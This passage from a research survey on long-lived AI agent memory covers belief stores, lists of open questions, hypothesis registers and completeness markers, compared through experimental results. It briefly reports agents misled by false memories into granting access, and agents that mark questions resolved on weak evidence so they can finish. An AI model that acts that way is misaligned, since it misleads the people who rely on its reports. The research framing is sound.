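| Only the most likely candidate | 22.6 | 28.7% |

Keeping the alternatives accounts for most of the difference on ALFWorld, while the scores matter more on LoCoMo. But the single-candidate version doesn't represent ordinary memory well. Mem0 also commits to one conclusion per entry, and in the same experiments it reached 35.2 on LoCoMo and completed 39.8 percent of the ALFWorld tasks. So part of the drop probably comes from removing components that the rest of BeliefMem needs, rather than from committing to one answer.

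LoCoMo may also be a poor test of the benefits of uncertainty. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested another memory that keeps a probability for each possible answer. On 385 LoCoMo questions, Singh replaced its probability updates with the rule "keep the newest value". The F1 score fell only slightly, from 36.8 to 36.3, and a more lenient AI grader's score rose from 69.6 to 72.5. Singh attributes this to most LoCoMo facts coming up once or simply changing, so the questions rarely require weighing unreliable evidence against better evidence.

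Singh then wrote 60 short scenarios that did require it, with statements that varied in how confident they sounded. The memory now used hedges such as "maybe" to estimate how reliable each statement was. In the realistic scenarios, it answered every question correctly. Keeping the newest value scored 67 percent, and a language model that read all the statements in order scored 90 percent. In scenarios where the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant, the memory answered no questions correctly. BeliefMem's accuracy would similarly depend heavily on the strength d. A model that recognized a timeout during a bulk import as weak evidence of an outage could give it a low d, but the minimum starting score of 0.7 would override this for the first timeout.

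Liao and colleagues also tested how BeliefMem recovers from errors. They selected 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion ranked high at read time and the correct one didn't appear, then updated the memory ten times with a mixture of valid and misleading observations. In BeliefMem, the correct conclusion overtook the wrong one after 4.75 updates on average, and did so nearly twice as often as in a memory that stores only one conclusion. This is encouraging, but the researchers supplied the observations themselves. An experiment on self-reinforcing error would have to let the agent decide whether to try API X again.

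### UAPM's Profile, Buffer and Rulebook

UAPM writes short descriptions of people for recommendation and question-answering services. Kim and colleagues give the example of a fantasy fan who rates a fantasy drawing guide three out of five. The reader may be tiring of fantasy or may not care for drawing guides. Later the reader gives a fantasy novel five and another drawing guide three, which favors the second explanation. A system that had already recorded "losing interest in fantasy" would have made worse predictions in the meantime. In the book data Kim and colleagues used, 6.3 percent of ratings were low ratings in a genre the person usually rated highly. After 64 percent of these, the person rated the same genre four or higher again within the next ten books.

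UAPM uses two models. A task model predicts the person's next rating, tag or preferred answer, and a manager model compares the predictions with what the person did and updates the records. The task model reads only the Profile, which holds well-supported claims in at most 128 or 256 tokens, depending on the task. Each claim is marked as general or as limited to a certain situation.

The Buffer holds the interpretations that remain open. Each entry contains a hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and what would settle it, so it is close to a complete open question. The Rulebook contains the manager's rules for the individual user, such as how many consistent ratings to wait for before changing the Profile. When the manager considers a hypothesis well enough supported, it promotes the hypothesis by deleting the Buffer entry and adding a claim to the Profile. UAPM decides when to commit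 to an interpretation, but it doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

In a similar memory for the coding agent, the Buffer would hold three possible causes of the timeouts: an outage, a rate limit or an expired key. The model running the import would find nothing about the timeouts in its Profile.

### Training with recorded future behavior

Training a manager to wait is difficult. The obvious reward is whether an update improves the next prediction, but moving something to the Buffer leaves the Profile unchanged, so it doesn't affect that prediction. Kim and colleagues solve this with historical data, in which they already know what each person did later.

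Training starts with two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. A stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol, writes example updates for both. For the copy that will become the manager, it receives only the information the manager would have at the time. For the other copy, the teacher, it also receives the rest of the person's history, but is instructed not to write down any fact revealed only later. The manager then writes its own updates. The teacher, which has access to the person's later behavior, calculates how likely it would have been to write the same thing at each point, including whether to put a claim in the Profile or the Buffer. Training combines this guidance with the reward for better predictions. Once in use, the manager has no access to future behavior.

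Training matters a lot at this model size. On LaMP-2, where the task is to predict which of 15 tags a person will give a movie, the full system reached 0.531 accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B with the same three components but no training reached 0.467, which was worse than asking it to rewrite a profile after each new movie (0.493). GPT-6.1-sol reached 0.521 with instructions alone, so a strong model may need less training.

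### What the Buffer contributed

Kim and colleagues retrained the system without the Buffer, without the Rulebook, and with neither. On LaMP-2, they also replaced the pair with an unstructured notepad of the same total size.

| Version | LaMP-2 accuracy | Amazon Books error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, Buffer and Rulebook | 0.531 | 0.580 |
| Profile and Rulebook | 0.486 | 0.590 |
| Profile and Buffer | 0.485 | 0.604 |
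| Profile only | 0.482 | 0.596 |
| Profile and plain notepad | 0.504 | Not tested |

The error for Amazon Books is the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating. Adding a Buffer without a Rulebook produced a larger error than having neither. Kim and colleagues suggest that a Buffer helps little without criteria for when to act on what it holds. That fits the LaMP-2 results, where each component adds almost nothing alone but the two together add five points. The notepad recovers a little under half of that gain, so some of the benefit comes from having room for private notes and some from organizing them. However, the researchers trained each version only once, so a difference as small as 0.596 versus 0.604 could be chance.

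The full system's advantage was clearer in predictions that followed an ambiguous event, such as a low rating in a favorite genre. For these predictions, removing the Buffer raised the error on Amazon Books from 0.687 to 0.719, about three times the increase across all predictions.

The manager left most of the hypotheses it recorded unresolved. When the data ended, 78.5 percent were still in the Buffer on Amazon Books, 63.5 percent on LaMP-2 and 67.9 percent on LaMP-QA, the question-answering task. It promoted only 39 of the 1,540 hypotheses. Some were still useful, since between 15 and 18 percent of the changes to the Profile cited a Buffer entry as evidence. But the longest history had only 105 interactions, and an agent that works for months would accumulate far more hypotheses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that longer histories may need some way of removing old ones.

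### Should the acting model see the doubts?

UAPM's task model loses little by not seeing the doubts, because it only predicts a rating and can't ask the person or run a test. A coding agent can act on such doubts. If it reads "outage, rate limit or expired key; retry after an hour", it can make that check, or start the import slowly in case there is a limit. If it finds no record of the timeouts, it will probably send the next batch at full speed and hit the same problem. A manager that hides the question from the agent would have to arrange the check itself or give the agent a specific instruction, such as to send requests slowly.

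However, reading a possible answer can bias a model even when it is able to check that answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions by searching small collections of invented documents. In some runs, the user first suggested a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of nine models, but Xiao and Yu detected no drop in the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. In the two GPT-5.6 models, the suggestion also made the agents' searches much less likely to find any document that contradicted it. Similarly, an agent that reads "API X may be down" in its memory might search for reports of outages and never look at its own request rate. But the suggestion in the experiment came from a user and named a single answer. Listing three candidates together might bias the agent less, or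 even counteract the bias.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models act on a doubt that they can see. Kwon gave five models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families a false memory that a user called Alice was an administrator, then asked them to decide on access requests. When the memory presented this as fact, all five wrongly granted access in 81 percent of cases. When it described Alice as "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models never granted access, and the other three did in 24 to 40 percent of cases. The wording of a doubt can therefore change what an agent does, but the models weren't good at telling a bad memory from a good one. In a related test, a separate "unverified" label had no effect on two of them. An explicit warning not to trust the memory made every model escalate every request, even when the memory was correct. When the agent could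 consult an official directory, the three models tested got every decision right. This favors showing a doubt together with the check that would resolve it, rather than only a score such as 0.7.

Doubts also have to survive the next summary of the memory if the acting model is to see them. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, compared notes that recorded a doubt in a labeled field, such as one for certainty, with notes that put the same doubt in brackets after the claim. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived heavy compression in 30 percent of the labeled notes and 14 percent of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56 and 41 percent. Making the bracketed remark longer didn't help. Labels helped least for claims on which sources conflicted, and made almost no difference there with Sonnet 4.5. Only seven of the 60 claims were of this kind, but this is the case closest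 to a memory that holds several possible answers.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing the stored candidates to the acting model or hiding them from it. When Liao and colleagues hid the scores, the acting model still saw every candidate. Kim and colleagues removed the Buffer but never showed its contents to the task model, and they did not run BeliefMem for comparison. A direct test would give the same agent the same stored candidates and vary only whether the acting model sees them with scores, without scores, or not at all because a manager handles them. The agent would have to be free to decide whether to call API X again, and the researchers would have to record how often it did so and how often it was right.

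## Does a written list of open questions help an agent decide what to do next?

Within a single task, a list of open questions can help an agent choose its next step if the agent uses the list to decide what to look for. The most direct evidence comes from SLEUTH, a note-taking scheme from July 2026. In its tests, a list of questions helped only when the agent also kept a ranked list of possible answers. There is much less evidence about questions that stay open for weeks, and most of it is developers' descriptions of their own tools.

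### How SLEUTH works

Liu designed SLEUTH (*Track, Rank, Crack*, 2026) for multi-hop questions, which require an agent to find several facts in sequence. One test question is who won the IndyCar race in a certain city. To identify the city, the agent must find out who performed the album *Mingus Plays Piano*, which state that musician came from, and what that state's largest city is. Each step is easy, but as search results pile up in the context, agents lose track of what they have established and what they still need.

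SLEUTH consists of instructions in the prompt. After every search, the agent writes out three lists in full:

- Confirmed facts, each with the title of its source.
- Active hypotheses, meaning possible answers. Each has a confidence level (high, medium or low) and the numbers of the facts that support or contradict it.
- Open questions, each with a proposed search and a priority.

The agent updates the lists by adding any new facts, then adjusting its confidence in each hypothesis. It removes the questions it has answered and adds new ones, favoring those whose answers would most change the ranking of the hypotheses. Finally, it runs the search attached to the highest-priority question. If no questions are left and it has high confidence in one hypothesis, it answers.

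Liu's published example leaves out the hypotheses, so the table below shows a full update for the API X case. The agent has just opened its account page to check the key.

| List | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed facts | F1: Four requests timed out within ten minutes on 3 March (request log) | F1, and F2: The key is valid until 30 June (account page) |
| Active hypotheses | Outage, rate limit and expired key: all medium, supported by F1 | Outage and rate limit: medium, supported by F1. Expired key: low, contradicted by F2 |
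| Open questions | Is the key valid? Open the account page. High priority | (removed) |
| | Did the provider report an outage on 3 March? Read its status page. Medium priority | Same question, now high priority |
| Next action | Open the account page | Read the status page |

In Liu's own example, the agent with SLEUTH correctly named Mario Andretti after 11 turns. An agent without SLEUTH also retrieved every passage it needed, but it searched again for Mingus's biography and Arizona's largest city, which it no longer needed, and ran out of turns.

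### What each list contributed

Liu compared several versions on 405 four-step questions. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind today's best models, and had 20 turns per question.

| Notes the agent keeps | Answers that exactly match the reference |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Free-form notes | 41.7% |
| Sourced facts | 49.9% |
| Facts and open questions | 47.7% |
| Facts and ranked hypotheses | 48.9% |
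| Facts, hypotheses and open questions | 53.1% |

Most of the gain came from the list of sourced facts. Giving the agent space for free-form notes made no difference. The structured versions also had a rule telling the agent to copy its answer word for word from its facts, which helps when answers are scored by exact match. On two-step questions, the rule probably explains part of SLEUTH's lead, because the share of answers that were right but too wordy fell from 13.3 to 8.1 percent. On four-step questions, that share was 4.4 percent with or without SLEUTH.

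Adding questions to the facts lowered the score by 2.2 points, or about nine test questions. A drop that size on one test set could be chance, but facts with questions scored below facts alone on all five sets that Liu used.

According to Liu, a question is useful when it helps the agent choose between hypotheses. In the table for API X, the agent should read the status page because a reported outage would favor one of the two remaining hypotheses. An agent with no list of hypotheses has little reason to put this question ahead of any other gap in its knowledge. Liu's account also fits Olsson and Westlund's theory, in which a question is just the set of its possible answers.

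Another of Liu's tests fits this explanation less well. When the prompt told the agent to look specifically for evidence that would distinguish between its hypotheses, it answered only 47.2 percent of the questions correctly. By the middle of a run, often only one plausible answer remained, so the agent invented alternatives and spent its turns eliminating them. The three lists do work better together, but Liu's experiments don't establish why.

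The agent also has to keep the lists up to date. GLM-5, a model from another family, followed the format on only about 15 percent of turns when Liu gave it the same prompt. It answered 29.9 percent of the four-step questions correctly, compared with 37.8 percent without SLEUTH, so rarely updated lists were worse than no lists. Liu then made the format more explicit and had the software reject incomplete notes, without counting rejected attempts as turns. With these changes, GLM-5 followed the format on about 99 percent of turns and answered 48.9 percent of the questions correctly.

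### When to stop asking

SLEUTH made over-checking more common. With no stopping rule, the SLEUTH agent used all 20 turns without answering in 24.7 percent of the four-step runs, compared with 17.8 percent for the agent that kept no notes. In 92 percent of SLEUTH's unanswered runs, the correct answer had already appeared in the agent's history, although this doesn't prove that the agent could have picked it out.

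Liu therefore added a commitment trigger. At turn 14, if the agent has at least two confirmed facts, the software prompts it to stop searching and answer from its notes. This reduced the share of unanswered questions to 11.1 percent and raised the overall score from 49.1 to 53.1 percent. Accuracy on the questions the agent answered fell from 64.6 to 58.9 percent, presumably because the trigger made it answer harder questions. For the agent without notes, the same trigger raised the score by only 0.2 points.

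An empty question list worked badly as a stopping point. When Liu let the trigger fire only if no questions remained, rather than at a fixed turn, the score fell by about four points because the trigger hardly ever fired. In a multi-hop problem, each answer raises the next question, so the list doesn't empty until the end.

Liu also tried having the agent divide the problem into smaller questions at the start and give its answer once it had marked them all as resolved. The agent scored 47.2 percent, lower than with no stopping rule. According to Liu, the agent's first list could miss a step, and the agent could mark a question as resolved on weak evidence so it could finish. The same problems could occur if a coding agent had to clear the questions in its memory before reporting a task as complete.

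### Using gaps to direct a search

*LongHarness* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a question close to this one. Its agent searches collections too large for any context window and keeps two stores. One holds statements with links to their source passages. The other holds the agent's current conclusions, hypotheses and remaining gaps. Each gap identifies information that could establish or change a conclusion.

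On OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about Treasury documents, the full system answered 60.2 percent of 133 questions correctly in the first version and 61.1 percent of 90 harder questions in the second. When Huang and colleagues kept both stores but removed the instructions to search for information that would fill the gaps, the scores dropped to 55.6 and 53.3 percent. The agent got the same scores when it had neither store and relied on its history. The differences are uncertain because they amount to six and seven questions, but they suggest that recording gaps does little if the agent isn't told to act on them.

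Free-form notes did no better in Huang and colleagues' experiment than in Liu's. When the researchers replaced the structured conclusions with notes that could hold the same material, including unresolved questions, the agent scored 53.4 and 53.3 percent.

The agent in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) keeps one list of what it still needs to find and another of what it has concluded, and uses both to choose the next document. To isolate the effect of showing the agent these lists, Diehl and Lim included a control condition in which the agent kept updating them but the software left them out of later prompts. They compared the two conditions using two models on three sets of questions. Showing the lists produced a statistically significant gain in two of the six combinations, of 2.45 and 4.83 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

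That is a small part of the system's advantage, which ranged from 8.3 to 32.8 points over an agent that simply read and answered. Much of the rest may come from the final step, where a new call to the model includes only the original question and the source text, without any mistaken conclusions the agent may have reached earlier. The whole process averaged 4.85 model calls per question, compared with 12.41 for a method that retried failed attempts and 35.29 for one that checked every step.

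An agent can only list the gaps it recognizes, and the list of needs was often incomplete. On the hardest of the three sets, about 37 percent of all questions ended without an exact answer after the agent failed to read at least one passage it needed.

It can also work on a recognized gap for a long time without getting anywhere. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, address this in a system called Progression of States (PoS). PoS separates epistemic gaps, which are things the agent needs to learn, from achievement gaps, which are things it needs to bring about. In the API X case, "what caused the timeouts?" is an epistemic gap, and "the remaining records are not imported" is an achievement gap. The agent keeps the full list but works on one gap at a time. To detect when it is stuck, PoS looks at a recent stretch of steps and calculates

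health = 1 − max(Pₑ, Pₐ) × max(S, R)

Pₑ and Pₐ are the shares of epistemic and achievement gaps open at the start of the stretch that stayed open throughout. S is the share of steps that made no progress, and R measures how often the agent returned to the same situation. Suppose three of four epistemic gaps stayed open, there were no achievement gaps, eight of ten steps made no progress, and R was 0.5. The health score would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the score falls to a set threshold, PoS restricts what the agent may do next. The agent must seek new evidence that separates the possible answers if the gap is epistemic, or change something relevant to the task if it is an achievement gap.

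Luo and colleagues tested PoS on 103 cases in which an agent diagnoses failures in software services, a task close to the API X problem. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS diagnosed 38.8 percent correctly, compared with 24.3 percent for an agent that worked from its raw history. When PoS could not detect stuck gaps and recover from them, it diagnosed 34.0 percent correctly. However, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the agent with the raw history. Luo and colleagues did not test a version without the gap lists, so it isn't clear how much those lists contributed.

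### Hypothesis logs in research agents

Agents that do scientific research have to manage questions over longer runs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave such an agent a permanent register of hypotheses, called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Each hypothesis has a probability, and every change to it goes into a log that the agent cannot overwrite. The agent can raise or lower the probability only when it attaches a piece of evidence and certifies that the evidence is sound. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" when the probability is 0.8 or above and "refuted" when it is 0.2 or below. The agent can make a hypothesis dormant if it can't test it further, but it has to give a reason.

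Takahara and Mizoguchi asked agents to work out which crystal structures a simulation model favors for a family of compounds, and why. Using GPT-5.5, the agent with the register settled every hypothesis it proposed. An agent that only planned and replanned spent 83 percent of its research steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. Part of that difference arose because only the agent with the register had a tool for recording beliefs. The researchers compared the steps the two agents took, not the quality of their final answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the register led to better science.

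Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) did measure results in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Their system, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses, the evidence for and against each one, and directions the agent has not yet explored. When the agent first submits an answer, EpiCompass shows it the whole tree, and the agent can confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

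EpiCompass raised the share of correct laws from 46.6 to 60.9 percent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, where an agent experiments in simulated worlds to discover altered laws of physics. Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 243 runs. In 15.7 percent of runs without EpiCompass and 9.5 percent with it, the agent recognized conflicting evidence but kept its belief. Errors from exploring too narrowly fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 percent, a difference of about five runs. The record of unexplored directions may therefore have helped less than the record of evidence. Yu and colleagues suggest that identifying a gap may not be enough to produce a more informative hypothesis.

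Choosing which hypothesis to test can matter as well. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, built HypoExplore, which designs neural networks to classify images. It gives each hypothesis a confidence c between 0 and 1. In each round, it selects up to four hypotheses to test, two that look promising and two that are most uncertain according to the formula

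uncertainty = 1 − |2c − 1|

This is highest when c is 0.5. HypoExplore's best network correctly classified 94.11 percent of the images in a standard test. When Koo and colleagues kept the memory of hypotheses but removed this selection rule, progress was slower and the best network was clearly worse. As with LongHarness, the record was more useful when it determined what the agent did next.

### Task lists that last beyond a session

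Developers of coding agents use written lists to carry unfinished work from one session to the next. In one Anthropic experiment, an agent divided a product specification into tasks, and a second agent completed them one feature at a time, leaving files for later sessions. According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, a software vendor's summary, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website contained more than 200 features. All were first marked as failing, so the agent couldn't simply decide that it was done. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, another summary, describes sessions that start with reading the progress notes and end with updating them. It also reports that models were less likely to damage a list in JSON, a structured data format, than one in Markdown, which is closer to ordinary text.

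Beads, an issue tracker for coding agents, stores tasks and the links between them. One issue can block another, belong to a larger one, or carry a "discovered-from" link to the work the agent was doing when it found the issue. The agent can then ask which work is ready to start. For API X, the agent could file "find out why requests timed out on 3 March", link it to the import where it noticed the problem, and set it to block the next bulk import. An agent that tried to start that import weeks later would see the question even if it never searched its notes for "API X". Ram's program AQUA similarly stored each question with the task that needed the answer.

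An issue tracker can help an agent decide what to do next only if the agent files the issue. An earlier version of the Beads documentation claims that agents automatically record problems they would otherwise skip when they are short of context space, but this is the developer's description, not an experimental result. Most items in these lists are also tasks rather than open questions. A feature is finished when it passes its test, but there may be no single test that settles what causes some timeouts.

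The controlled experiments cover much shorter periods. SLEUTH's agent had 20 turns per question and LongHarness's had 200 steps, while Takahara and Mizoguchi limited their research runs to 24 hours. Anthropic describes sessions of several hours even for its newer coding system, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the system's longest design run lasted four hours. To find out whether open questions help over weeks, researchers would have to leave them in an agent's memory and record how often, in later sessions, the agent retrieved them, answered them correctly, and acted differently as a result.

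Better models may also reduce the need for such lists. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, which become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic added resets to its software. A stronger model may not need SLEUTH's reminders during a 20-turn search. It would still need some record of its questions between sessions, since nothing else carries over.

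### Closing a question

A long-lived agent needs rules for closing questions, or it will investigate them forever or drop them at random. In most of these systems, the agent that proposed an answer also decides whether the answer is good enough. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol enforces its thresholds, but the agent supplies the probability and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well from the start, or it may not have tested them hard enough. They propose automatic checks where possible, or an independent agent to review the evidence.

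Some evidence supports using a separate reviewer. In PoS, a component called the Belief Sentinel checks each change to the agent's beliefs and gaps for contradictions and missing support. When Luo and colleagues removed it, performance fell by 0.3 to 14.9 points across all four of their benchmarks and all three models. The Sentinel uses the same model as the agent, so the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger reviewer. However, it accounted for almost half of all tokens in the software-failure cases. Anthropic's newer coding system also has a separate evaluator. An agent could use fewer tokens by closing routine questions itself and requiring a second check only for those that could lead to damaging actions.

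It also helps to write down what would settle a question before looking for the answer. In Anthropic's feature list, each feature comes with a test that the agent runs in a browser, as a human user would. For API X, the entry could say that the agent can attribute the failures to a rate limit if spaced-out requests succeed and a burst fails again. A source that supports an answer is not enough to settle the question. In one of Liu's examples, the agent had to identify the city where someone went to work during the California gold rush. It correctly confirmed from a source that Samuel Brannan had worked in San Francisco, but never considered Sacramento, the city the question meant. SLEUTH doesn't allow an agent to retract a confirmed fact, so the mistake remained. A long-lived memory should keep closed questions with their evidence and rejected answers, so that a later session can reopen them.

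An agent that has to act before it knows the answer to a question should leave the question open. SLEUTH doesn't need to separate acting from closing a question, because its work ends when it answers. But a coding agent that has to finish an import tonight can send its requests slowly and leave the cause of the timeouts open. The entry should then record that the agent slowed its requests as a precaution, not that it found a rate limit.

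None of these experiments tested expiry dates for questions, but dormancy is a reasonable model. If the project stops using API X, the agent can mark the question as dormant and record why. A later session can revive it if the project uses the API again. A fixed expiry date would be riskier, because a question can remain important even if nobody has worked on it for months. A date that prompts a review would make more sense.

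Without a rule like this, the backlog can grow quickly. After 50 rounds, HypoExplore had accumulated 117 hypotheses, of which 19 were confirmed, 3 were refuted and 95 were still uncertain. In the Uncertainty-aware Adaptive Profile Manager, most recorded hypotheses were also unresolved when the data ended. Weaker models may leave more hypotheses open. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's experiment, GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36 percent open, while GPT-5.5 left none.

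Old questions take up context and distract the agent. SLEUTH's agent rewrites all its notes every turn, which raised the cost of four-step questions by a third even though it usually had only one or two questions open. Rewriting 95 open questions every turn would be impractical, so a long-lived agent would have to load only those relevant to its current task. Deleting the rest would be a mistake, though, because an unconfirmed hypothesis can still be useful. The hypothesis behind HypoExplore's best network had three experiments for it and two against, and its confidence of 0.601 was below the system's threshold for confirmation.

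Uncertainty alone is also a poor guide to which questions deserve attention. HypoExplore's formula gives the highest score to any hypothesis with a confidence of 0.5, even if little depends on it. Huang and colleagues' agent checks whether any remaining gap could change its answer before it submits that answer. A coding agent could apply the same test before each action. The cause of the timeouts matters if the agent is about to run another bulk import, but not if it is about to correct a spelling mistake in the documentation.

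## Can an agent tell what its memory does not contain?

An agent can recognize a gap in its memory if the memory marks it, for example with an open question, an empty field or a note that a list is complete. Without such marks, the agent can learn very little from an empty search result. Database designers have worked on this problem for decades, and their solutions apply fairly well to agent memory. In experiments from 2026, language models judged a memory about as well as its records allowed, but real memory systems often kept poor records.

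### Open and closed worlds

A knowledge base is a collection of facts, usually stored as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland". *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to interpret a missing fact. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the knowledge base doesn't contain is false. Under the open-world assumption, it may be true or false. If someone asks whether Curie was an Australian citizen and the knowledge base contains no such fact, the answer is "no" under the first assumption and "unknown" under the second.

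The closed-world assumption suits a payroll database, which should list every employee, but not agent memory, because an agent saves only a small part of what it comes across. Under the open-world assumption, however, an agent can never answer "no" just because a fact is missing, however thorough its notes are. Even if it had listed every service that a project uses, it could not conclude from the list that the project has no payment service.

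A compromise is to treat only some parts of the knowledge base as closed. The partial completeness assumption is that a knowledge base with at least one value for a property has all of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds in practice, but it fails in their sample knowledge base, which lists only Polish citizenship for Curie, although she also held Russian and French citizenship.

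It is safer to state explicitly which parts are complete. Let K be the knowledge base, Kⁱ an ideal one that contains every true fact in its domain, and σ a selection of facts, such as all awards won by Marie Curie. K is complete for σ if

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

Nobody has access to Kⁱ, so somebody has to vouch for a completeness statement, and they may be wrong. Anyone who accepts the statement can draw negative conclusions from it. If the list of students Curie advised is complete, she advised nobody else. A known total can also show how much is missing. If Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, its recall for her awards (the share of true facts that it contains) is 2/37, or about 5.4 percent. An agent that has noted "the import calls three services" but has entries for only two knows that one is missing, though not which one.

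### Null, unknown value and no value

Databases usually mark a gap with null. In a column for the number of books a person owns, zero means the person owns none, and null means the database has no number. Null can also mean that the property doesn't apply, as with the fuel consumption of an electric car. Edgar Codd, who introduced the relational model that most databases use, later proposed separate markers for missing and inapplicable values, but few database designers adopted them.

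Null can also hide records from a search. In SQL, the standard database query language, comparing null with a number gives "unknown", and an ordinary query then omits the record as if the comparison were false. A search for services whose rate limit is not 100 requests per minute would therefore leave out every service whose limit is null.

Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's public knowledge base, has separate markers for "unknown value" and "no value". In *add title attribute to non-custom-value signifier*, a discussion on the foundation's software tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, contributors proposed explaining "unknown value" as meaning that the community believes a value exists but doesn't know what it is, and "no value" as meaning that the community believes there is none. A peer reviewer of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* gives the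 example of a work's publisher. An unpublished work has no publisher, but a published work may have one that nobody has identified.

The same distinction matters for the coding agent that is about to run another bulk import through API X.

| What the memory holds about API X's rate limit | Answer to "How many requests per minute can we send?" | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | "I have no record of a limit" | Read the provider's documentation |
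| "There is a limit, but the provider doesn't publish it" | "There is a limit, but I don't know the number" | Start slowly, or ask the provider |
| "The provider confirmed that there is no limit" | "As many as we like" | Send the batch at full speed |

An agent that made the closed-world assumption would respond to the missing entry by sending the batch at full speed.

Wikidata editors rarely record that something doesn't exist. Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2020), in *Negative Statements Considered Useful*, counted about 135,000 "no value" statements in Wikidata in August 2021, such as the statement that Angela Merkel has no children. More than half were about two properties, and most of these recorded that a feature of Antarctica belongs to no country or that an artwork isn't a sequel. According to *Wikidata Constraints on MARS (Extended Technical Report)* (2020), it is also unclear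 whether "no value" means no value at all or only none under the same qualifiers (the details attached to a statement). An agent's note that API X has no rate limit could similarly be true only of the paid plan.

A memory can't record everything that is false, because the list would be practically endless. Arnaout and colleagues therefore select negative statements by comparing a subject with its peers. Several physicists comparable to Stephen Hawking won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the fact that Hawking did not is worth recording. By the same reasoning, if every other service in a project has a rate limit, the agent should record that API X has none. It should distinguish that statement from a note such as "read the documentation on 5 March and found no limit". The note saves a later session from repeating the search, but a limit could still be documented elsewhere.

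### Judging a memory before searching it

Psychologists use the term metamemory for people's judgments about their own memory. One example is the feeling of knowing, the sense that you could recall an answer that hasn't come to mind yet. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a model in which this feeling determines how long a person keeps searching their memory. People give up sooner when the feeling is weak, which saves effort on searches that would probably fail. The feeling can be wrong, because a question that merely sounds familiar can strengthen it.

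In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) tested whether language models can make comparable judgments about an external memory before retrieving anything from it. The coverage judgment is whether the memory holds anything on the question. The obligation judgment is whether it holds a record that would make the answer wrong if the agent relied on that record. For example, if a user plans a hike for Saturday and then cancels it, an agent that retrieves only the plan will tell the user to pack for the hike.

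The models saw only a summary of the memory. The summary gave how many records were active, superseded, retracted or expired, and the names of attributes such as "hiking_preference", but none of their values. By default, it listed which attributes had superseded content but gave only counts for retracted and expired records.

Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of the same memory. One question is what to expect on the user's next trip to the Brazilian Carnival. In one version the trip is planned, in another the user has cancelled it, and in the third the memory has no record of it. Since the wording is always the same, a model can't infer the right judgment from the question alone.

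The study compared five language models with a name lookup, a simple program that measures how similar the question is to each name on the superseded list. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means that every memory with an obsolete record on the matter ranked above every memory without one. When the relevant attribute was on the list, the lookup scored 0.92. The three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored 0.93 to 0.94, which was not reliably better. However, the lists were very short, averaging 2.6 names.

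When Mullick and Tüzün padded the list to 60 names, the lookup's score fell to 0.74. Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07, so they led the lookup by 0.13 to 0.14, but the other three models, including Opus 5, dropped to its level or below. Part of this lead may have come from the length of the list, because the version with the obsolete record always had slightly more names. With length held constant, Sol still led by 0.09, but Luna's lead was less certain. A model may therefore be worth its cost once a memory has accumulated many attributes, as is usual for an agent that works for months.

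The counts helped only the stronger models. In the Carnival example, canceling the trip raises the number of retracted records from zero to one but leaves the list of names unchanged. The three stronger models took the higher count as a sign that the trip might be canceled, while GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored it. A count also can't identify which plan the user canceled. When the summary also named the retracted and expired attributes, Opus 5's overall score rose from 0.84 to 0.91 and the lookup's from 0.77 to 0.88.

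These summaries were all accurate because Mullick and Tüzün derived them from the known facts about invented users. They also tested metadata written by FR-Bank, their own earlier memory system. On a broader set of 661 questions, using FR-Bank's metadata lowered the scores from 0.73 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.82 to 0.71 for Haiku 4.5, and from 0.75 to 0.59 for the lookup. FR-Bank had marked 5,968 entries as stale, compared with about 102 in the reference data. Yet it still had an active entry stating the old fact after 72 percent of the changes that made a fact obsolete. The most promising improvement is to how the memory records changes at write time, because a better model can't recover a cancellation that was never recorded.

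Names also matter for the coverage judgment. When Mullick and Tüzün limited the summary to what two other systems, Mem0 and A-MEM, could express, GPT-4.1 mini's coverage scores fell by 0.10 and 0.11. Restoring the names brought the scores back to 0.88 and 0.90.

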